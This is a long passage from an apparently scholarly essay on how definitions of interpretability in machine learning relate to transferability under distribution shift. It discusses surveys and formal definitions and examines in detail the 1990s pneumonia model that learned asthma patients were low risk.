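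The two classes of model did not differ significantly on either task, and participants found the interpretable ones more confusing. This does not show that the classes are equal, and it does not test simulatability. Everyone received a ranking of the inputs by importance, even for the black box, so people could often guess the output without knowing any of the calculation. Bell and colleagues compare this to using a television without knowing how it makes a picture.

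People simulated decision trees best in the study by Slack and colleagues, but when Bell and colleagues asked participants for the most important input, they did worst with trees. Many picked whatever was at the top of the tree or at the end of a branch, despite having the ranking in front of them. For the housing tree, the 76 answers split 30, 24, 20 and 2 between four inputs. For the linear regression, 71 of 84 people chose the same one. Some of the confusion came from the question, which showed a particular house but asked about the model as a whole. Even so, people who can follow a tree's path might misjudge which inputs the tree depends on most, and they would need to know that to decide whether to trust it in a new setting.

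## Later definitions of interpretability and where they put transferability

Researchers have proposed several definitions of interpretability since Lipton's paper, and they disagree about whether interpretability includes transferability, a model's ability to keep working in new situations. A definition has to specify what a person must be able to do with a model, because people can carry out a decision tree's calculation correctly and still misjudge which inputs the tree depends on.

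### Judging an explanation by its task

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) defined interpretability as the ability to explain a system to people or present it in terms they understand. They conceded that explanation was still hard to define formally, so their definition leaves open what "explain" and "understand" mean. Their main contribution was a way of measuring whether explanations work.

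Doshi-Velez and Kim thought researchers relied on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it". Some researchers showed that a system was useful in an application and inferred that it must be interpretable. Others declared a class of models, such as sparse linear models, interpretable and then looked for the best model in that class. Neither approach provides a way to compare the interpretability of a model that uses few inputs with that of a model that uses few typical examples.

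Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three kinds of evaluation. In application-grounded evaluation, experts do their real job with the help of an explanation. Researchers might measure, for example, whether doctors catch more errors when diagnosing patients. Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and simpler tasks. In forward simulation, people receive an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they say what would need to change to get a different output. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal stand-in for quality, such as the depth of a decision tree. It makes most sense once experiments with people have validated the stand-in.

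Doshi-Velez and Kim treat robustness, which they describe as reaching a certain level of performance when inputs or parameters vary, as a separate goal that interpretability helps people check. Such checks are necessary because a system's formal objective and tests leave out some of what people want from it, which they call incompleteness. They distinguish this from uncertainty that can be calculated, such as the error in an estimate of a missile's position. Nobody can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail, so passing all the tests leaves an unknown risk, and an explanation might expose part of it. An unforeseen distribution shift is a clear case of incompleteness, but a shift that has already happened is less so, because a team can collect data from the new setting and measure the error.

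This definition does not imply transferability. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. An explanation could therefore score perfectly even if the model was wrong about every patient at a new hospital. It would also succeed in an application-grounded evaluation if it led the doctors there to notice the errors.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also hold that some systems, such as postal-code sorting, need no explanation, either because mistakes matter little or because long use has shown that the system works. The second reason assumes that conditions will not change.

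### Pursuing the goals without the concept

Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) argued that the word "interpretability" lacks a precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms. Without an adequate account of the concept, nobody can judge whether a technical feature, such as a short list of rules, captures it. Krishnan also argued that people often want interpretability as a means to a further end, such as justifying decisions or avoiding discrimination, and might do better to pursue that end directly. Making interpretability the goal "artificially constrains the solution space", because it treats one possible solution as if it were the problem.

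Krishnan also separated the causes of an output from its justification. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, quotes Krishnan's comparison with someone who, asked for their reasons, replies "with an account of how their neurons are firing". Knowing the causes of an output also does not establish whether a model will transfer. A full record of a network's calculation would show how it came to label a scan as a tumour, but whether the same features indicate tumours at another hospital depends on that hospital's patients and scanners, which the record does not cover. A radiologist could still use the record to identify which features to ask about.

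Krishnan's advice works well for transferability when data from the new setting are available. A hospital can label 400 of its own scans and count the model's mistakes. If the true error rate is 10%, the estimate will usually be within three percentage points of it, and nobody needs to understand the model. The advice is harder to follow when the new conditions have not yet occurred or when waiting for mistakes would be dangerous. Krishnan did not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept, and these situations are a good reason to keep it.

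In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Thomas Grote (2023) treats opacity in medicine much as Krishnan recommends, as a problem insofar as it could undermine two ends: ensuring that a model generalises, and helping clinicians and machines make good decisions together. On this view, transfer is one of the main reasons to care about opacity, but the remedy could be an explanation, a simpler model or a good track record.

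### Transferability as a property of explainable models

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 works, brought transferability closer to the definition. They use "interpretability" for a passive feature of a model, the degree to which it makes sense to an observer. "Explainability" is broader and covers any procedure meant to clarify how a model works. They call a system explainable to a given audience if it gives that audience enough detail, or good enough reasons, to see how it works. The same logistic regression could therefore be explainable to a statistician but not to a patient. The definition does not mention performance.

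The survey then lists nine goals of explainability, including all of Lipton's desiderata. One of these goals is transferability, which Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also say should be among "the resulting properties of an explainable model". They add that not every transferable model is explainable.

They are surely right that a model can transfer without being explainable, since an opaque network can do well in a new setting. The claim that explainable models should transfer is harder to assess, because "should" is ambiguous. It might express an expectation that explainable models will transfer, which would be an empirical claim that the passage supports with reasons but no measurements. Or it might express a requirement, which would add a condition missing from the survey's own definition.

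The flu clinic's formula without age is a counterexample to both versions. Anyone who can add can understand how it works, yet it ranked the next year's risks in the wrong order. To keep the requirement, one would have to say that the formula stopped being explainable when the clinic changed its vaccination policy, even though it was no harder to understand. Murtaza's definition has the same problem because it also built transferability into interpretability.

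The survey may also mean something weaker by transferability than Lipton did. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues say people split data into training and test sets mainly because they want models to transfer, whereas Lipton used the word for what such a split cannot measure.

Another passage in the survey shows how easily the two ideas can be confused. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call linear models transparent because a user can understand how such a model will behave in every situation it may face. Anyone can work out in advance what the clinic's formula will predict for next year's patients, but that doesn't tell them whether the predictions will be correct.

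### Whether explanation reveals a model's boundaries

One of the survey's reasons for linking explanation to transfer is that explanation may make it easier to find the boundaries of a model. The best example of this comes from physics. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, point to Newton's law of gravity,

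$$F=\frac{G\,m_1m_2}{r^2}.$$

As the distance $r$ shrinks towards zero, the force grows without limit. Anyone who can read the formula knows to avoid that region, even without data from it. The danger would be much harder to see in a neural network trained to predict the same forces.

However, a formula shows only some of the limits on where it holds. Newton's law also gets Mercury's orbit slightly wrong, and you can't tell this from the equation. Astronomers discovered the discrepancy by measurement, and explaining it required general relativity.

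Visible boundaries can even mislead, as they do with the clinic's two formulas. The formula with age predicts a risk of $0.029-0.055=-0.026$ for a vaccinated young person. Risk can't be negative, so a reader can see at once that something is wrong with the model. The formula without age predicts risks of 8.2% and 5.6%, which both look reasonable. A reader who judged the models by their visible faults would choose the one without age, which failed the next year.

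Gambhir and colleagues use "interpretability" for understanding a model's structure and "explainability" for connecting that structure to existing knowledge of the subject. In their sense, Newton's law is equally interpretable whatever the value of $G$, even if someone sets $G$ to 1 in standard units and makes every predicted force about 15 billion times too large. A reader can find the problem at $r=0$ from structure alone, but has to know whom clinics vaccinate first to spot the missing age variable.

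Explainability in their sense is slightly connected to generalisation. Their example of a maximally unexplainable model is a look-up table that stores every training example with its answer. It fits the data perfectly but predicts nothing about unseen cases, so there is no general pattern to connect to physics. Requiring a general pattern rules out pure memorisation, but the pattern may hold only where the model's data came from.

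Gambhir and colleagues also describe a way to find where a model is valid without examining how it works. Physicists often train a fast network to imitate a slow simulation, and they can establish where the imitation is valid by testing it in extreme conditions where they already know what should happen. This is close to what Krishnan recommends, but it works because an established theory supplies the right answers, and a hospital has no such theory for its future patients.

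### Whether users can reuse what they understood

The survey's other reason is that someone who understands the relations inside a model can reuse that knowledge in another problem. Newton's law is again a favourable case. Gambhir and colleagues note that one can predict closed orbits from the form of the law alone, without the value of $G$ or any data. A person who learned this from our solar system could apply it to planets around another star.

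In this example, a person's knowledge transfers to the new setting, where the model might never run. The person could learn something useful from the model whether its error there would be large or small. So even if the survey is right that understanding helps users in this way, it does not follow that transferability is a property of the model.

The benefit also depends on whether the relation the model found holds in both places. Someone who understands the formula's arithmetic may still wrongly conclude from the clinic's +0.026 that the vaccine raises the risk of flu, and will then apply that conclusion at the next clinic. Opaque models can spread errors too, but a clear formula makes this mistake easier to remember and repeat.

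### What the survey's count measures

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues tabulated which of the surveyed works pursued each goal. Transferability was the second most common goal, with 50 works, behind informativeness with 111. Trustworthiness had nine and causality seven. Based on these counts, researchers might widely regard transfer as a benefit of explanation.

The survey's description of the count suggests otherwise. The count covers works whose stated reason for explaining a model was to understand what is needed "to reuse it or to improve its performance". Improving a model need not involve a new environment. For example, an engineer could use an explanation to find mislabelled training images and so raise the model's score on a test set from the same distribution. Reuse could mean running the model at another hospital, but it could also mean adapting part of it to a different task.

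The categories also overlap heavily, with 38 of the 50 works under transferability also listed under informativeness. One of the 50 is Lipton's own paper, which offers no method for achieving transfer. The table gives only reference numbers, so finding out how many of the works consider a change of environment would require reading them. The count shows that researchers often explain models to do something further with them, but it is weak evidence that they expect interpretable models to cope better with distribution shift.

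### Interpretability as agreement between a model and a user

Later researchers tried to meet Lipton's demand for a specific definition with mathematics. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, define interpretability as a kind of agreement between a model $m$ and a user, whose reasoning they represent as a function $h$. A translation $\tau$ turns the model's inputs and outputs into the user's terms. The model is interpretable for that user if

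$$\tau(m(x))=h(\tau(x))\quad\text{for every input }x.$$

The left side runs the model and translates the result. The right side translates the input and lets the user work out the answer. In their example, a model receives two numbers describing a picture of a digit that is either 0 or 1. A user translates the first number as "it is a one" and the second as "it is red". Given the input $(0,0)$, the model outputs 1, which translates as "even". The user reasons that the digit is not a one, so it must be a zero, which is even. The two sides agree for this input. If they agree for every input, the model is fully interpretable for this user, and if they agree for only some, it is partially interpretable.

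Barbiero and colleagues point out that checking the agreement on training examples does not guarantee it for unseen ones. Checking every possible input is hopeless, since even an image of 100 black or white pixels has $2^{100}$ versions, or about $10^{30}$. They therefore look for conditions under which a small number of checks is enough. The model must work through a set of concepts $C$ that is much smaller than the set of inputs $X$ but keeps nearly all the information about the output $Y$,

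$$I(Y;C)\approx I(Y;X),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Once the concepts are known, the remaining inputs must add nothing. The translation must also be sound, so that a word and its translation pick out the same objects. A check on one object then covers every object with the same concept values. With ten yes-or-no concepts there are only 1,024 combinations to check.

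This result is about how agreement between the model and the user generalises. The definition does not include the correct answer. Suppose a user believes that vaccination raises the risk of flu, and a model predicts "higher risk" for the vaccinated and "lower risk" for everyone else. Their predictions match for every possible patient, so under this definition the model is completely interpretable for this user, even though both will be wrong about flu risk next year.

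What $h$ represents determines whether anything about transfer follows. If $h$ is the user's prediction of the model's output, as in forward simulation, agreement shows only that the user knows the model well. If $h$ is the user's own judgement about the world, as in the example with digits, a fully interpretable model makes exactly the same mistakes as its user in every environment, so it transfers well if the user's judgement does. The user would also learn little from such a model, though it might save time.

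Another difficulty with the condition on information is that mutual information depends on the distribution of the data, so a set of concepts can meet the condition in training but lose relevant information after the distribution shifts. If a clinic had vaccinated all of its old patients and none of its young ones, vaccination status would carry the same information as age group in its records, and "vaccinated" alone would count as a sufficient set of concepts. It would no longer be sufficient once the clinic started vaccinating young patients.

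### Guarantees that hold outside the training data

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping group of researchers, comes closest to formally linking interpretability and transfer. It starts with a user who has a fixed vocabulary of concepts, a way of judging how far each applies, and limited time to think. A model is interpretable for this user if it meets three conditions.

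The model's concepts must match the user's. If a change $g$ to an object $z$ makes it larger in the user's eyes, the model's score for "size" must rise too. For a concept $w$, and for every change $g$ that increases $w$ according to the user,

$$c_w(g\cdot z)>c_w(z).$$

The output must also depend on the concepts alone. If a change leaves all the concept scores $c$ as they were, it must leave the prediction $f$ as it was:

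$$f(g\cdot z)=f(z)\quad\text{whenever}\quad c(g\cdot z)=c(z).$$

Finally, the model must combine the concepts in a way the user can follow. For a user who can handle only linear functions, the condition is that the value at any point equals the average of the values at equal distances on either side,

$$f(c)=\tfrac12\big(f(c+\delta)+f(c-\delta)\big).$$

A straight line passes this test, while $f(c)=c^2$ misses by $\delta^2$.

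Barbiero and colleagues describe two ways to impose these conditions. Engineers can penalise violations during training or build the model so that violations are impossible. In controlled experiments, conditions imposed through penalties held only approximately and only on the training distribution, while conditions built into the architecture also held on out-of-distribution samples.

This guarantee covers unfamiliar data and gives some protection against spurious correlations. For example, a concept-based model might recognise apples only by how round and how small they are. If all the training photographs of apples came from orchards, an ordinary network might learn to rely on green leaves. The concept-based model cannot do so directly, and moving an apple to a kitchen will not change the prediction as long as the scores for "round" and "small" stay the same.

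That proviso matters because the scores themselves come from training. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods at best enforce the match between the model's concepts and the user's during training or repair it afterwards, and that building it in efficiently at scale is an open problem. Under certain mathematical conditions, their own formula for building it in can guarantee the right order for pairs of objects that a person has ranked, but a new object may still get the wrong score. If the model gives apples a higher roundness score when there are leaves in the background, the spurious correlation can again affect its predictions through that score.

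Their test of three models that process both images and text shows that a named concept can be unreliable. They made copies of a picture of a handwritten digit in increasingly strong red and checked whether each model ranked the copies correctly. All three models' rankings deviated significantly from the true order, and two models sometimes changed their answer when the same two pictures swapped places. For one of these two, Moondream2, the researchers recovered a perfect ranking by matching each picture to ordered examples in the model's internal representation. That representation contained the information needed to rank the pictures, but the model's stated judgements of "red" did not reflect it.

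Even perfect concepts would not guarantee correct predictions. In a market that sells small, round plums, the apple model will call the plums apples. It will still satisfy all three conditions, because they concern only how the prediction depends on the concepts, not whether those concepts identify apples in that market.

The protection can also reduce accuracy. Barbiero and colleagues trained small language models on simple stories, using 623 concepts. When predictions could use only the concepts, the model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts the next word) was more than ten times that of an ordinary model. Adding a second component closed most of the gap, but it also lets the model use patterns outside the concepts. In their preferred design, engineers can switch this component off, but perplexity then returns to roughly the level of the concept-only model.

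### How researchers and practitioners use explanations

Precise definitions like these are still unusual, and few of the 617 papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined contained one. Of those papers, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, or whether explanations match the model, but only 11% included a user study to test whether explanations help people.

The researchers also surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods in their work. Twenty wanted to understand patterns in their data, twenty to increase trust and eighteen to debug a model. When choosing a method, eighteen considered how easy it was to implement, and only ten considered whether it was backed by rigorous research. Fifteen did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it.

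Even so, 26 of the 34 said that the methods had helped moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more likely to take part. They also note that earlier research found practitioners who were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. Because the sample is so small, the survey is better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are.

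Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that the field should put foundations ahead of new methods, and they answer three objections. One is that many current methods are broken, so researchers shouldn't build theory on them. They reply that foundations need not be theorems about existing methods and can instead set the goals and tests for future ones. Another is that quick empirical work helps practitioners sooner. They agree that such work can be useful but think that neglecting principles wastes effort in the long run.

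The most serious objection is that deep learning succeeded before anyone had a theory of it, so explanation methods might do the same. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning researchers could see progress in improving test scores, while explanation research has no comparable signal. This reply is persuasive for vague aims such as increasing trust. It is less persuasive for transfer, because researchers can measure the error in a new setting and check whether an explanation helped to reduce it.

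Their proposed evaluation standard would suit such a study. They treat properties such as sparsity or stability as hypotheses, which researchers should test by checking whether explanations with more of the property help people do a particular task better. Barbiero and colleagues disagree in part, holding that once a user's requirements are fixed, mathematics and measurement can establish whether a model meets them, without a user study. The two views are compatible if people help choose the requirements, but proving that a model meets requirements nobody needs would have little value.

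### Three ways to connect transfer with interpretability

These definitions connect transfer with interpretability in three different ways, and each calls for different evidence.

Transfer can be a goal, where someone wants a model to work in a new setting and hopes that an interpretation will help. Lipton, Doshi-Velez and Kim, and Grote all treat it this way. Researchers could test whether the interpretation helps by giving two teams the same model but only one team the interpretation, then comparing the errors in the new setting after both teams have made their changes. The clinic's formula without age might do well in this test, because a nurse who reads the +0.026 could realise that age is missing.

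Transfer can also be a property of interpretable models, as Barredo Arrieta and colleagues suggest. Testing this would mean comparing interpretable and opaque models with the same training data and similar test scores. If the claim is right, the interpretable ones should have a lower error $R_Q$ on the new distribution $Q$ without human correction. The clinic's formula counts against the claim because it is as readable as a model can be and still fails.

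Or transfer can be a test that an interpretation must pass. Suppose researchers study a model $f$ on familiar data and arrive at an interpretation that yields its own predictions $e(x)$ of what the model will output. The interpretation passes if the disagreement

$$\Pr_{x\sim Q}\big[e(x)\neq f(x)\big]$$

is small on the new data. Barbiero and colleagues have something similar in mind when they say that user studies could refute the claim that people can predict a model's behaviour on unseen inputs. The true answers play no part in this test. The clinic's formula passes perfectly, because the formula is the model, and it does so while getting the patients' risks in the wrong order. A simple approximation to a neural network can do the opposite, and stop matching the network in a new setting where the network itself still predicts well.

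## The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

The best-known case of people reading a model and finding a pattern that would fail in use comes from a 1990s project on pneumonia. Lipton made it the first example in the passage on transferability. Several models learned the pattern, and the case involved two episodes about twenty years apart, though retellings often describe one model that learned something dangerous and one team that caught it.

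### The 1990s project

Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. They had the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, with 46 findings for each patient. About 11% of the patients died in hospital. The researchers trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

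*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models, including a logistic regression, sets of if-then rules and a neural network. The researchers used each model to select a given share of patients as likely survivors, then counted how many of those patients died. When they selected about 30% of patients, fewer than 1.5% of those selected died, whichever model they used. For shares between 10% and 60%, the eight error rates stayed within one percentage point of each other.

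All of these patients had been in hospital, so the data could not show what happens to people treated at home. Cooper and colleagues explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, as did Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) in an earlier paper on the rule learner, *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. Randomly assigning patients to hospital or home would have given the ideal data, but Cooper and colleagues pointed out that this would be unethical because it would send some severely ill people home.

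Neither paper mentions a problem with asthma. That part of the story comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). Rich Caruana had worked on the original project. According to that paper, the researchers found that the rule learner had produced a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. The neural networks were the most accurate models and a strong candidate for a clinical trial. Nobody could interpret the networks, but the researchers reasoned that networks trained on such data must have learned the same pattern.

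The researchers knew several ways to repair a neural network's treatment of asthma, such as retraining it without the asthma patients. They rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed repair. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. They went forward only with models they could read, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing one weight from negative to zero or positive.

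In the second episode, the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model, called a GA2M, on the same patients with the same split, and it learned the pattern again. In the first episode, researchers had found the problem in a rule-based model and decided against using a neural network. Most retellings feature the GA2M, which did not exist at that time.

### How much accuracy was at stake

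Caruana and colleagues compared models by AUC, the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Model | AUC on the 4,352 test patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.854 |
| GA2M | 0.858 |

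The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 in AUC on these data, so the GA2M roughly matched them. Part of its advantage over logistic regression came from using exact ages and test results. When Caruana and colleagues gave it the coarse ranges that medical experts had drawn up for the logistic regression, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

They also mention a much wider gap on a second dataset, 0.86 for a neural network against 0.77 for logistic regression. Those figures match *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which covered 2,287 patients, including some treated at home. The gap exaggerates how much less accurate a readable model has to be. The logistic regression had scored 0.829 with 800 training patients and dropped to 0.774 with 1,601, possibly because of how the researchers selected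 its inputs. A set of 35 rules scored 0.851, which was not statistically significantly different from the best network's 0.863.

The 2005 models predicted "dire outcomes", which included death, severe complications and some admissions to intensive care. They would count an asthma patient who entered intensive care with respiratory failure and survived as a dire outcome, whereas a model that predicts death would count the same patient as a survivor. Neither the 35 rules nor the logistic regression used asthma as an input. The asthma rule therefore probably came from the first dataset, though it doesn't appear in any of the project's papers.

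Cooper and colleagues argued in 2005 that even small gains in accuracy were worth pursuing, a very different lesson from the one Caruana later drew. They estimated that following the neural network's advice could save almost $1.5 billion a year in the United States. That estimate also assumed that patients would have fared the same at home as in hospital. The network would have sent 394 of the 686 test patients home, but doctors had hospitalised 132 of those 394, so nobody knows how those 132 would have fared at home.

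### How a GA2M works

GA2M is short for a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions. It adds up one curve for each input and one surface for each of a few selected pairs of inputs. If $p$ is the probability of death,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{(i,j)\in S}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j).$$

The left side is the log odds of death, $\beta_0$ sets the average risk, and $S$ is the set of selected pairs. In logistic regression every $f_j$ is a straight line, but here it can take any shape. The training algorithm first fits the curves with many small decision trees. It then ranks all possible pairs by how well they account for the remaining errors and keeps the best. For pneumonia it kept 10 of 1,035 pairs, which gave 56 terms in all.

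An engineer can plot each curve as a graph and each surface as a heat map, so the model is highly decomposable in Lipton's terms. It is also just about simulatable, because someone with patience could read 56 values off the plots and add them up.

The curve for age is about −0.27 for patients under 50, crosses zero at around 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. The average risk of about 10% corresponds to log odds of −2.2, so an 86-year-old whose other terms are all zero has log odds of −1.85, or a 13.6% risk of death. The asthma term has one value for people with asthma and another for everyone else, and the value for asthma is negative. If it were −0.3, the same patient with asthma would have log odds of −2.15, or a 10.4% risk. Subtracting 0.3 multiplies the odds of death by $e^{-0.3}\approx 0.74$ whatever the patient's other findings, so a reader can judge the term by itself.

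Editing the model means changing such a value. Setting the asthma term to zero would return the patient's risk to 13.6%, and setting it to +0.3 would raise it to 17.5%. Training centres each term to average zero over the training patients, so deleting a term leaves their average score unchanged.

The plots also exposed a problem unrelated to treatment. The database recorded both normal and missing heart rates as 0, so 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0 and none had one between 40 and 120. At a hospital that records a normal pulse as 70, the model would use a part of the curve that no patient data supported. Testing the model on patients from the original hospitals could not have revealed this, because their data had the same gap.

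### Why the pattern was true and still dangerous

Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. This worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Writing $t$ for the kind of care a patient receives,

$$P(\text{death}\mid\text{asthma})=\sum_t P(\text{death}\mid\text{asthma},t)\,P(t\mid\text{asthma}).$$

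Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of asthma patients die in intensive care, 15% on an ordinary ward and 30% at home. If hospitals put 90% of them in intensive care and 10% on a ward, the overall death rate is $0.9\times5\%+0.1\times15\%=6\%$, well below the average of 11%, and a model that predicts 6% is right. If a hospital then sends these patients home because of the prediction, 30% of them die. The prediction fails because the hospital has withdrawn the care that kept the death rate at 6%. The disease and the patients have not changed, unlike loan applicants who change their behaviour to suit a credit model.

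Retraining the model would not permanently fix the problem either. After training on the new deaths, it would rate asthma patients as high risk, and doctors would go back to treating them intensively. Asthma would then look safe again in later records.

Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, argue that the real mistake was applying a model to the wrong question. The researchers trained their models to predict whether a patient would survive with the usual hospital care, but wanted to know whether the patient would survive without it. Lasko and his colleagues complain that later writers overlooked the assumption stated in 1997 and blamed machine learning for picking up a strange pattern.

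This is persuasive because it explains why more records of the same kind would not have helped. $P(\text{death}\mid\text{asthma},\text{home})$ cannot be estimated from patients who were all in hospital. It also fits with treating the case as a distribution shift, since the shift occurs when a hospital acts on the answer to the wrong question. But Lasko and colleagues are themselves imprecise about the history, because they credit the 2015 work with finding the asthma problem, although that paper reports that the rule learner had revealed it two decades earlier.

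The explanation about intensive care came from outside the model, since none of the 46 findings records what care a patient received. Doctors might also have admitted asthma patients with milder pneumonia as a precaution, in which case part of their low risk would remain even if they were treated at home. The asthma term would look the same on the plot under either explanation, but the right correction would be different.

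### What reading the models achieved

The researchers needed both the rule, which showed them the pattern, and knowledge of asthma, which let them recognize that the pattern would not hold for patients sent home. Being readable did not make the models transfer better. The rules, the logistic regression and the GA2M all learned that asthma lowers the risk, and any of them would have made asthma patients look like better candidates for home treatment if nobody had intervened. The case therefore supports the idea that people can use an interpretation to prevent a failure, but counts against the idea that readable models avoid fragile patterns on their own. Dimitriadis and colleagues later tested the second idea directly on models of this type.

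People can also inspect one model and use another. The researchers learned from the rules to distrust the neural networks too, because the problem lay in the data. A team could train a readable model only to look for such problems and then repair an opaque one, though the team would still not know what else the opaque model had learned. In a talk on healthcare, Caruana (2017) was stricter, insisting that a human expert must be able to understand and edit a model before it is used.

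Caruana and colleagues did not compare edited and unedited models on patients treated at home, so the size of the benefit is unknown. There is some evidence on the broader assumption that patients at low risk in hospital can safely go home. In *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia*, Fine, Auble and colleagues (1997) used the same 14,199 patients to build a rule that sorts people into five risk classes. They checked it on 38,039 other inpatients and on the 2,287 patients of the second dataset. Cooper and colleagues also cite a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving doctors a mortality model's output reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients' well-being. The assumption may therefore hold for most patients, but an average over all patients could easily hide harm to a small group such as people with asthma.

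Doctors can also correct for a readable model's flaws without editing it. The version of Fine's rule in MSD Manuals' *Risk Stratification for Community-Acquired Pneumonia (the Pneumonia Severity Index)* recommends home treatment for patients with up to 90 points. Low blood oxygen adds only 10 points, but many clinicians consider it an absolute reason for admission, according to the manual.

### Whether editing one term is enough

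*GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that lets doctors redraw a model's curves on screen. As they edit, the tool shows the effect on performance and describes the patients affected. It also keeps a history of edits so that doctors can undo them. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes a physician who used the tool on the pneumonia GA2M to set the asthma term to average risk and smooth out a sudden rise in the age curve between 81 and 87.

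The performance display is little help in judging an edit like the one to asthma. The pattern holds for hospital patients, so removing it should make the model slightly worse at predicting their deaths, and a mistaken edit would do the same. To tell a good edit from a mistaken one, the physician would need data on patients treated at home or would have to rely on medical knowledge.

Setting the asthma term to zero does not make the model ignore asthma, because other inputs also carry information about it. One of the 46 findings is a count of how many of ten diseases, including asthma, a patient has. A patient with asthma and none of the other nine has a count of one instead of zero, and the GA2M predicts a lower risk for patients with a count of zero.

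It also matters whether an engineer deletes a term from a finished model or removes the input and retrains. The flu clinic's model with age shows the difference. If the clinic removes age and retrains, the weight on vaccination becomes

$$\tilde\beta_v=\beta_v+\beta_a\,\delta=-0.055+0.135\times0.6=+0.026,$$

where $\beta_v$ and $\beta_a$ are the original weights on vaccination and old age, and $\delta$ is the share of old people among the vaccinated (0.8) minus their share among the unvaccinated (0.2). The effect of age has moved into the vaccination weight. If the clinic instead deletes the age term and leaves the rest alone, the weight stays at −0.055.

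Similarly, a pneumonia model retrained without the asthma variable could learn that wheezing lowers the risk, because wheezing is among the 46 findings and people with asthma often wheeze. Doctors might then send the same patients home, citing wheezing instead of asthma. Deleting the asthma term from a finished GA2M avoids this, unless training had already spread the benefit of intensive care over several terms, as may well have happened here. Caruana and colleagues found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and suspected that these patients too had received earlier or more aggressive care. They proposed removing or editing both terms if further investigation confirmed their suspicion.

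The researchers of the 1990s did not notice those two problems, even though their models were readable. Their rule sets contained 90 to 427 rules, so a reader could easily miss something. The GA2M's plots were apparently easier to check, but both problems also stood out because they contradicted what doctors expect.

A harmful pattern that agrees with medical knowledge would be much harder to find. For example, a heart condition might kill 14% of pneumonia patients in hospital, where they get extra monitoring, and 40% at home. The model would correctly learn that the condition raises the risk somewhat above the average of 11%. A doctor looking at the plot would see the expected increase and leave the curve unchanged. The model would still badly underestimate the danger of sending these patients home.

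An alternative to editing is to restrict a model to inputs that cause the outcome. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) did this with a neural network for intensive care in *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care*. They trained it on patients aged 75 or under, tested it on older ones, and report that it generalised better across patient groups than the methods they compared it with. But restricting the pneumonia model to causal inputs would probably not have removed the asthma term. If Caruana's explanation is right, asthma did cause better survival, by getting patients into intensive care. That effect depended on the hospitals' treatment policy, which a test on older patients does not change.

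Another approach adds medical knowledge before training. *Causally Constrained and Uncertainty-Aware Cardiopulmonary Risk Prediction* (2026) describes models of heart and lung risk that do this. Before anyone looks at the outcomes, each input gets a published value or range, a direction only, or no constraint. In a test on 1,974 people, the method raised the AUC for ten-year risk from 0.789 to 0.807. It also did better than the same model with its weights fixed at the published values. These people came from the same study as the training data, so the result does not measure transfer.

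A constraint on direction would have stopped the pneumonia model from learning that asthma lowers the risk. A constraint on range could also correct the imagined heart condition, where the learned effect has the right direction but is too small, provided the published range describes patients treated at home. A range taken from studies of hospital patients would repeat the original mistake.

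## Credit scores and adversarial images

In two of Lipton's three examples of failed transfer, people change the inputs to influence the model's prediction. Borrowers adjust their credit records, and attackers alter images. The pneumonia patients in the third example did nothing to influence their predictions. The credit model is easy to read, unlike the image classifiers.

### How a scorecard works

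A credit score ranks people by how likely they are to repay a loan. Lipton reported that FICO, an American company that sells such scores, used logistic regression to train its models and gave interpretability as a reason. The inputs were quantities grouped into ranges, such as the number of late payments, the average age of accounts and the debt ratio (the amount owed divided by the credit limit).

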